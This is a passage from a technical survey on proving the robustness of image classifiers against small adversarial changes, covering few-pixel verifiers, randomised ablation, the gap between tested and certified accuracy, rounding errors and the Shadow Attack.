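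*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) lets the input image guide the diffusion model over several steps instead of one. Each of these steps gives an attacker another chance to influence the result. To limit the total influence, the method uses ideas from differential privacy, a theory developed to limit how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person.

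## Proving that a few changed pixels cannot matter

The verifiers in the last section start from a range for every pixel value. Those ranges don't describe a few-pixel attacker, who can set a pixel to any value but can change at most k pixels. If a verifier ignored the k-pixel limit, it would have to consider every possible image, and no useful network gives all images the same answer.

The limit also makes the allowed set non-convex, meaning a straight line between two allowed images can pass outside it. For example, the image halfway between two images that each change a different pixel has two changed pixels. The set is a collection of boxes, one for each choice of k pixel positions. A 28 by 28 image has 784 boxes for k = 1, 80 million for k = 3 and about 2.4 trillion for k = 5.

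### One pixel at a time

If an attacker can change only one pixel, a verifier can check each position separately. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 positions, so the verifier solves 1,024 box problems, each allowing one pixel to take any colour while the rest of the image stays fixed. If it proves all of them safe, no one-pixel attack on that image can succeed.

A single calculation for all positions would be quicker, but it is often too loose. Take an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, measured from mid-grey so that each runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Both are 0 in the original, and the margin is

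0.6 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

If one pixel may change, the lowest possible margin is 0.1, so the image is safe. Linear relaxation replaces each ReLU with the upper line 0.5x + 0.25, because either pixel might change. The bound becomes 0.1 − 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which drops to −0.15 when one pixel moves to 0.5, so it cannot prove that the image is safe. When the verifier checks one pixel position at a time, the other pixel stays at 0 and its ReLU is exactly 0. For the first pixel, the bound is then 0.35 − 0.5x₁, which never falls below 0.1.

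Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, measured how much this matters on eight small networks, using 100 images for each. The CIFAR-10 network classified 70 images correctly, and an exact verifier had proved 61 of them safe against every one-pixel change. The single calculation proved none of the 61 safe. It also proved none on two networks for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. On five MNIST networks, the share of safe images it proved safe ranged from none of 94 to 94 of 97.

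### Covering many sets at once

For larger budgets, verifiers use the fact that a proof for a large set of pixels also covers every smaller set inside it. If an image is safe when pixels 1, 2 and 3 can take any value, it is also safe when only two of them change. A covering design is a list of larger sets, called blocks, chosen so that every set of k pixels lies inside at least one block.

Suppose an image has seven pixels, the attacker may change two, and the margin is 1.0. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the margin be linear, with pixel 1 able to lower it by at most 0.5, pixel 2 by 0.4, pixel 3 by 0.3, pixel 4 by 0.2, and pixels 5, 6 and 7 by 0.1 each. There are 21 pairs to check, but seven blocks of three pixels cover them all:

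| Pixels free to vary | Lowest margin |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | −0.2 |
| 1, 4, 5 | 0.2 |
| 1, 6, 7 | 0.3 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 0.3 |
| 2, 5, 7 | 0.4 |
| 3, 4, 7 | 0.4 |
| 3, 5, 6 | 0.5 |

Six blocks are safe, so the 18 pairs they contain are safe too. The remaining block fails only because it lets three pixels change at once. The verifier checks its three pairs separately and finds margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the image is safe. The proof took ten checks instead of 21.

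Calzone, published in 2023, was the first exact verifier to work this way. It samples random blocks of different sizes to measure how often the box verifier succeeds and how long it takes, then chooses the block sizes that should take the least total time. If the box verifier fails on a block of only k pixels, Calzone uses an exact solver on that block. Most proofs took minutes, and the hardest, at five pixels, took hours. Giving an exact solver the whole problem at once did not scale even to three pixels.

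*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) presents CoVerD, a faster successor that allows blocks of unequal size and predicts which covering will need the least computation. In one run allowing up to four changed pixels, 292,561 blocks replaced about 16 billion four-pixel sets, and the proof took about 23 minutes. Each block therefore had to cover more than 50,000 sets on average, roughly the number of four-pixel sets in a block of 35 pixels.

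### The convex hull

CoVerD's box verifier lets every pixel in a block change, although the attacker may change only k of them. In November 2025, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen removed this overestimate by computing the convex hull of the allowed inputs, which is the smallest convex set that contains them.

Whether an image is in the hull depends on how much each pixel changes, as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. Raising a value from 0.2 to 0.6 moves it halfway to 1, so it counts as 0.5. For a colour pixel, only the largest of its three fractions counts. An image with valid pixel values is in the hull exactly when its pixels' fractions add up to at most k.

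The hull contains many images that the attacker cannot make, but this does not loosen the bound when the function is linear. A linear function reaches its minimum at a corner of the hull, and every corner is an image with at most k changed pixels. The verifier only needs to calculate how far each pixel could lower the function and add up the k largest amounts. In the seven-pixel example these are 0.5 and 0.4, which leaves a margin of 0.1 and proves the image safe in one step.

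Real networks are not linear, and the slack in the ReLU lines made the single calculation fail on CIFAR-10. But inside a block most pixels stay fixed, so the slack is smaller. The new bound would have proved the block of pixels 1, 2 and 3 safe without splitting it. Adding the bound to CoVerD made the verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest robust images, with a geometric mean speedup of 3.16.

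Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen also tried a simpler set that doesn't require pixel values to be valid. In high dimensions its volume is almost the same as the hull's, but its bound is much worse, because one pixel can use up the whole budget. In the example, pixel 1 would count twice and the margin would fall to zero. With budgets of five or six pixels, even letting the whole block vary gave better results than this set.

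### FocusBranch

In a covering design, each attack must have a single block that contains all the pixels it changes, so the number of blocks grows quickly with the budget k. FocusBranch (Deng and colleagues, November 2026) drops this requirement. Each of its cases has a focus set of pixels and a level l, and covers every attack that changes at most k − l pixels outside the focus set.

With a budget of five pixels, for example, a case might have a focus set of one pixel and a level of 1. It covers every attack that changes this pixel and up to four others anywhere in the image. On an MNIST digit, one such proof rules out attacks on about 15.5 billion sets of five pixels, and 784 such proofs, one for each pixel, would rule out every attack within the budget.

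To bound a case, FocusBranch adds the l largest effects within the focus set to the k − l largest effects among the remaining pixels. In the seven-pixel example, if the focus set is pixel 7 and the level is 1, the largest possible drop is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, compared with 0.9 when any two pixels may change. The verifier applies the same rule at every layer, which also tightens the ReLU lines.

The full procedure is a form of branch-and-bound:

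1. Sample cases of different sizes and levels, estimate how often the bound succeeds and how long it takes, and choose the starting level that should be fastest.
2. Compute the bound for each case, and discard the case if the bound is positive.
3. If the bound fails and the focus set has more than l pixels, split the focus set with a covering design.
4. If the focus set has exactly l pixels and l is below k, make a new case for each pixel outside it, adding that pixel to the focus set and raising the level by one.
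5. If all k positions are fixed and the bound still fails, use an exact solver.

Both kinds of split help. On one fully connected network, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, FocusBranch used both to prove 61 of 70 images safe against five-pixel changes. It proved 56 using only covering designs and 49 using only the step that adds pixels.

Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks, usually with a limit of 30 minutes per image. They first ran σ-zero, a gradient-based attack, and excluded the images on which it succeeded. For five-pixel changes, FocusBranch proved 87.2 percent of the remaining images safe on fully connected networks and 85.9 percent on convolutional ones. The best earlier tool, CoVerD with the convex-hull bound, proved 42.5 and 61.4 percent. On the convolutional networks, much of the gain came from processing many cases at once on the graphics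 processor, which the earlier tool could not do.

Those percentages leave out images that the network misclassified before the attack and images on which the attack succeeded. The next table counts all 1,100 image tests on the 11 networks tested at every budget, so its columns show tested robust accuracy and certified accuracy.

| Pixels changed | Survived the attack | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by the earlier tool |
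|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85.5% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 76.3% | 71.1% |
| 5 | 67.3% | 58.3% | 34.1% |
| 6 | 58.7% | 33.4% | 11.9% |

With three changed pixels, the proofs cover every image that survived the attack, so the robust accuracy on these images is known exactly. With six, about a quarter of the images are undecided: the attack failed on them, but they were not proven robust. Some of them may be vulnerable, since σ-zero missed many adversarial examples in the earlier few-pixel tests.

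All 11 of these networks classify small greyscale images. The evidence on colour photographs comes from one CIFAR-10 network and ten images, with up to three pixels allowed to change. Five of the ten images were correctly classified and had no known adversarial example. FocusBranch proved four of those five safe, one more than the earlier tool.

The networks are also far smaller than those used in practice. The CIFAR-10 network has 4,852 neurons and the largest MNIST network has 34,688, while a standard ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 65,536 in its first layer alone. Larger images also make the search harder, because a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph has over a billion times as many sets of five pixels as an MNIST digit.

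### Voting on random subsets of pixels

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, avoid the search by changing the classifier. Their method resembles randomised smoothing, but it hides pixels instead of adding noise:

1. Keep r randomly chosen pixels and mark all the others as missing.
2. Classify what is left with a network trained on such images.
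3. Repeat this thousands of times and return the most frequent answer.

The proof counts how many votes an attacker can influence. If a sample contains none of the changed pixels, it is identical to the sample from the original image, so the network's vote is the same. Suppose a seven-pixel image has one changed pixel and each vote uses two pixels. Of the 21 possible pairs, 15 miss the changed pixel, so at most six votes can change. If "cat" won 18 of the 21 votes, it keeps at least 12, which is still a majority. If it won 16, it might keep only 10, which is not a majority, so the prediction cannot be certified.

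In general, with d pixels in the image and k of them changed, the share of votes that can change is at most

Δ = 1 − C(d − k, r) / C(d, r)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The answer is safe if the winning class's share of the votes is more than 0.5 + Δ. On MNIST with 45 pixels kept, Δ is 5.7 percent for one changed pixel and 37.8 percent for eight. A certificate for eight pixels therefore requires the winning class to have more than 87.8 percent of the votes.

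Keeping more pixels makes the network more accurate but lets the attacker influence more votes. The table shows the settings that best balance the two. The last column gives the largest number of changed pixels for which at least half of all test images have a certificate.

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy of an ordinary network | Median certified pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
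| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 99.1% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 93.0% | 7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 76.2% | 16 |

The network must distinguish missing pixels from black ones. Levine and Feizi encode each value s as the pair (s, 1 − s), so black is (0, 1), white is (1, 0) and a missing value is (0, 0). An alternative method replaced missing pixels with random values, so the network could not identify which pixels were real. That method's median certificate was four pixels on MNIST and only one colour channel of one pixel on ImageNet.

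These certificates rely on a sample of the possible votes. Levine and Feizi used 10,000 samples and a confidence level of 95 percent. *Almost Tight L0-Norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used 100,000 samples, a confidence level of 99.9 percent and a better way of estimating the vote shares. Its certified accuracy for five changed pixels was 63.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and 60.8 percent on ImageNet, with 500 test images from each. An ordinary ResNet-18 is only about 6 percent accurate on CIFAR-10 under the five-pixel attacks described earlier.

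Smoothing with normally distributed noise does much worse at certifying images against a few changed pixels. Turning five black pixels white is an l2 change of 3.87, far larger than most smoothing certificates cover. In the same comparison on CIFAR-10, this method certified 11.8 percent of images against one changed pixel and none against five.

Jia and colleagues also proved that their certificate for the top answer is the best possible without further assumptions about the network. For any larger number of changed pixels, some network with the same vote shares would lose its majority or tie. A stronger guarantee would need information about the network itself. Randomised ablation doesn't need that information, so it works on a ResNet-50, but its guarantee covers only the voting classifier, which has to run the network thousands of times for each image.

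## How far proofs lag behind tests, and what they leave out

On the standard image benchmarks, the networks that best withstand attacks differ from those with the strongest proofs of robustness. The table compares leading results of both kinds, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets.

| Test | Tested accuracy (clean) | Training | Certified accuracy (clean) | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 2/255 | 73.6% (88.6%) | Distillation from a PGD-trained network | 66.0% (83.5%) | MTL-IBP, checked with α,β-CROWN |
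| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 73.7% (93.7%) | TRADES with 300 million synthetic images | 40.4% (54.8%) | SortNet, a network with a bounded Lipschitz constant |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 83.7% at 0.5 (95.2%) | Adversarial training on l2 attacks | 55.8% at 0.42 (92.7%) | LipNeXt with synthetic images |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, l-infinity 1/255 | 25.3% (40.3%) | PGD training | 14.1% (28.6%) | CC-Dist, checked with branch-and-bound |
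| ImageNet at full size, l2 of 1 | – | – | 22.4% (41.0%) | LipNeXt |

Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 verification competition gives the certified figure at 2/255. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured the tested figure at 2/255 and listed SortNet's result at 8/255. The other tested CIFAR-10 figures are from RobustBench, and the LipNeXt results are from Hu and colleagues. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, tested both networks on the shrunken ImageNet pictures.

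Two rows make the gap look smaller than it is. The tested figure at 2/255 comes from a small seven-layer network. The RobustBench leader is 73.7 percent accurate under attack at 8/255. That budget includes every change of up to 2/255, so the model should do at least as well at 2/255, and probably much better. In the l2 row, the certificate covers a smaller radius than the test.

Proven and tested accuracy can't be compared directly on full-size ImageNet, because tests there usually use an l-infinity budget of 4/255, while the proofs use an l2 radius. Changing all 150,528 values of a photograph by 4/255 gives an l2 length of 6.1, far beyond the radius of 1 that LipNeXt certifies. Randomised smoothing has higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt on ImageNet, with the 71 percent at a radius of 0.5 reported earlier, but its certificates are statistical.

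### Where the gap comes from

A gap between a tested and a certified figure can have three causes. The attacks may have missed adversarial examples, the verifier's bounds may be too loose, or the certified network may really be less robust because training it to make proofs possible reduced its accuracy.

Results from Melis and colleagues make it possible to separate these causes at 8/255. They trained one network adversarially and another of the same design with their own certified method, AD-CERT. Its loss combines interval bounds with distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's probabilities. Here the student's outputs on attacked images have to match the teacher's outputs on clean ones.

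| Network and measure at 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Drop in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench leader, under attack | 93.7% | 73.7% | – |
| Seven-layer network with adversarial training, under attack | 73.6% | 42.0% | 31.7 points |
| Same design with AD-CERT, under attack | 53.7% | 36.7% | 5.3 points |
| Same AD-CERT network, proved | 53.7% | 35.8% | 0.9 points |

The true robust accuracy of the AD-CERT network lies between 35.8 and 36.7 percent, so weak attacks and loose bounds together account for less than one point of the gap. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports an even smaller difference for a network trained on interval bounds alone, with 35.4 percent robust accuracy tested and 35.3 percent certified. Making the network provable lowered its robust accuracy by 5.3 points and its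 clean accuracy by about 20 points.

Most of the drop comes from using a smaller network and less data. The need for provability is partly responsible for this too, since certified training has trouble benefiting from larger networks. Ladner and colleagues list two networks of different widths trained with MTL-IBP for 2/255. The wider one had higher clean accuracy (85.4 percent, against 83.5) but lower certified accuracy (60.3 percent, against 66.0). The verifier ran out of time on 6.6 percent of the test images with the narrower network and 14.3 percent with the wider one. The wider network's true robust accuracy could therefore be between 60.3 and 74.6 percent, and it may be the more robust of the two.

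Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant make better use of extra data. Adding synthetic images raised the certified accuracy of a LipNeXt with 256 million weights from 43.3 to 54.9 percent at an l2 radius of 0.42. Hu and colleagues found that, without those images, making the network even larger improved clean accuracy but reduced certified accuracy. They attribute the reduction to robust overfitting.

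At 2/255, loose bounds matter more. Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with CC-Dist, De Palma's method, in which the student copies the teacher's last hidden layer instead of its probabilities. Accuracy under attack was 70.0 percent for CC-Dist and 68.4 percent for AD-CERT, but the verifier proved 59.8 percent of images safe for CC-Dist and 65.2 percent for AD-CERT. De Palma reports 64.4 percent for CC-Dist with a different teacher, so the exact difference depends on the setup. Still, the comparison shows that the network with more proofs is not always the more robust one.

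### Why adversarially trained networks resist proof

The gap between proven and tested robustness is widest on networks that had only adversarial training. De Palma ran a branch-and-bound verifier on three such CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks, allowing up to 600 seconds per image. The certified figures cover the first 500 test images.

| Test | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
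| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 34.2% | 17.4% |

Melis and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds per image on similar networks but did not prove any of the first ten images safe in any of their five tests, even on MNIST.

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the points an attack finds, but it does not directly narrow the ranges of the hidden units, which verifiers depend on. Suppose two hidden units can each take any value from 0 to 1 within the allowed set but always stay within 0.01 of each other, and the margin is 0.5 + 10(h₁ − h₂). The margin never falls below 0.4, so the image is safe. Interval bounds do not account for this dependence and give a lower bound of −9.5, which fails to prove the image safe. Linear bounds are tighter, but their errors also build up over many layers. Wide ranges also leave more ReLUs unstable, so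 there are more cases to check.

When a network has 73 percent tested accuracy but 1 percent certified accuracy against l-infinity attacks, most of the gap probably comes from the verifier failing to prove robustness that exists. Exact comparisons by Tjeng and colleagues suggest this, since PGD found 93 percent of the errors on a small adversarially trained MNIST network. Nobody has confirmed it on large networks, so such a network could in principle still be very fragile. The same may not hold for other kinds of attack, since gradient attacks greatly overstated robustness in the few-pixel tests.

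### What verifiers can handle

The 2026 competition shows the current range of exact and nearly exact verification. These are some of its image and text problems:

| Task | Weights in the network | Input values | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNets | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
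| TinyImageNet, ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 |

The VGG-16 problems allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 percent). That rate is weak evidence about image classifiers in general, because almost a third of the problems involve the tiny sentence networks. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that runs PGD and then CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, settled 46 percent.

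The vision transformers are small even by the standards of the competition, and they classify only about 60 percent of clean images correctly. Brau and colleagues explain that transformers are also difficult for Lipschitz methods because an attention layer multiplies functions of the input together, so its rate of change has no upper limit. They know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Most vision-language models depend on transformers, so proofs lag furthest behind for the most widely used systems.

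### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate covers one input, one set of allowed perturbations and one mathematical description of the network. A verifier has to compute it again for every new image, which can take more than 1,000 seconds on the networks in the competition report.

Brau and colleagues also point out that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently labels a cat as a dog, the proof guarantees only that it will label nearby images the same way. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only test images that the network labels correctly, but once the network is in use, nobody has the correct labels to check against.

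Verifiers can also have bugs. In the competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave an incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. α,β-CROWN had one such case, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. A long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Rounding errors

Most verifiers use exact arithmetic in their proofs, but computers round. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right and 1 when the subtraction comes first. A network can therefore give slightly different scores on different hardware, and a margin just above zero in the proof can be negative when the network runs.

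Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used rounding errors to attack verified networks in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They took images that a complete verifier had only just declared safe and searched for changes within the budget that exploited the rounding. They found adversarial examples for these supposedly proven-safe images. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results. On an ordinary network, rounding matters mainly when the margin is tiny, but someone who supplies a malicious network can make the errors as large as they like.

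The competition's organisers faced the same problem when judging answers. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. In 2026, the altered input had to meet the limits exactly. If the network's output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but its counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. The organisers concede that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

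A verifier can account for rounding errors with sound arithmetic, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the final range includes all possible errors. If rounding can shift the margin by at most 0.0001, the proof needs a bound above 0.0001 instead of above zero. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, offers this kind of soundness on ordinary processors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding errors in Lipschitz certificates, using image classifiers with eight to twelve hidden layers. The verifier must still model the arithmetic of the machine that will run the network.

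### The price of sampling

Smoothing certificates can also be wrong by chance, and the risk adds up over many images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses common settings of 10,000 noisy copies per image and an error probability of at most 1 in 1,000. With these settings, up to ten certificates could be invalid on average over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly gets a new chance of a wrong certificate each time.

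Allowing a smaller error probability per certificate can almost eliminate this risk while only slightly reducing the certified radius. If σ is 0.25 and all 10,000 copies receive the same label, lowering the error probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million reduces the radius from 0.80 to 0.74. The chance of even one invalid certificate in the whole test set is then at most 1 in 1,000.

The amount of computation is harder to reduce. At the original error probability, smoothing can certify a radius of at most 0.62 with 1,000 copies and at most 0.95 with 100,000, so a hundred times as much computation raises the limit by only about half. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a method meant to make smoothing practical on small devices. Its tests used up to 100,000 samples on an Nvidia Jetson board and 10,000 on a Raspberry Pi.

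### Valid certificates for wrong labels

Better arithmetic and statistics do not help against an attacker who ignores the perturbation budget. *Breaking Certified Defenses* (Amin Ghiasi, Ali Shafahi and Tom Goldstein, 2020) demonstrated this with the Shadow Attack, which makes large but smooth changes to an image's colours and brightness, so the result looks like a natural photograph under different lighting. The attack chooses changes that make the classifier give the same wrong label to the altered image and to all images near it. The altered images received valid certificates under both randomised smoothing and a method based on interval bounds and CROWN, often with radii at least as large as those of real photographs.

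The certificate is still mathematically valid, but it covers only a small region around the image that the system receives, and the attacker had moved that image far from the original. Certified accuracy on a test set therefore still holds for attackers who stay within the budget. A certificate does not show that an unknown image is genuine or that its label is correct.

### Whether size limits are worth proving anything about

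The Shadow Attack supports the view of Gilmer and colleagues that limits on the size of a change fail to account for real attackers. Their objection is stronger for proofs than for tests, because a proof requires more computation, reduces clean accuracy more, and doesn't cover an attacker who exceeds the limit. Carlini and colleagues, however, regard these limits as a necessary first test. Brau and colleagues add that, even without an attacker, a safety-critical system needs a measure of the smallest disturbance that can break it.

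Whether a network needs to pass the small-change test depends on what the attacker controls. Someone who uploads an image file can set every pixel value, so they can exploit a network that fails at 8/255. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot make a precise change of 2/255 to thousands of values in the camera's image, so a network could in principle fail the test and still resist the sticker. The attacks on vision-language models described earlier are closer to the first case.

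Proofs can also cover sets of changes that are not defined by pixel distance. The competition includes problems about camera movement, sheared handwritten digits and reworded sentences. However, the camera problems allow only movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of around 0.00025 degrees, much smaller than any camera on a moving robot would experience. Researchers can sometimes describe a realistic set of changes, but proving anything about a large set remains difficult. Certificates for small changes are useful for comparing networks and ruling out one kind of attack on uploaded files, but they are weak evidence about security in general.

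Official guidance treats these defences as ways to reduce risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026). It classifies attacks by criteria including the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and describes ways of "mitigating and managing the consequences". The 2025 edition named adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the defences against adversarial examples that had held up best, but warned that all three trade accuracy for robustness and require extra computation.
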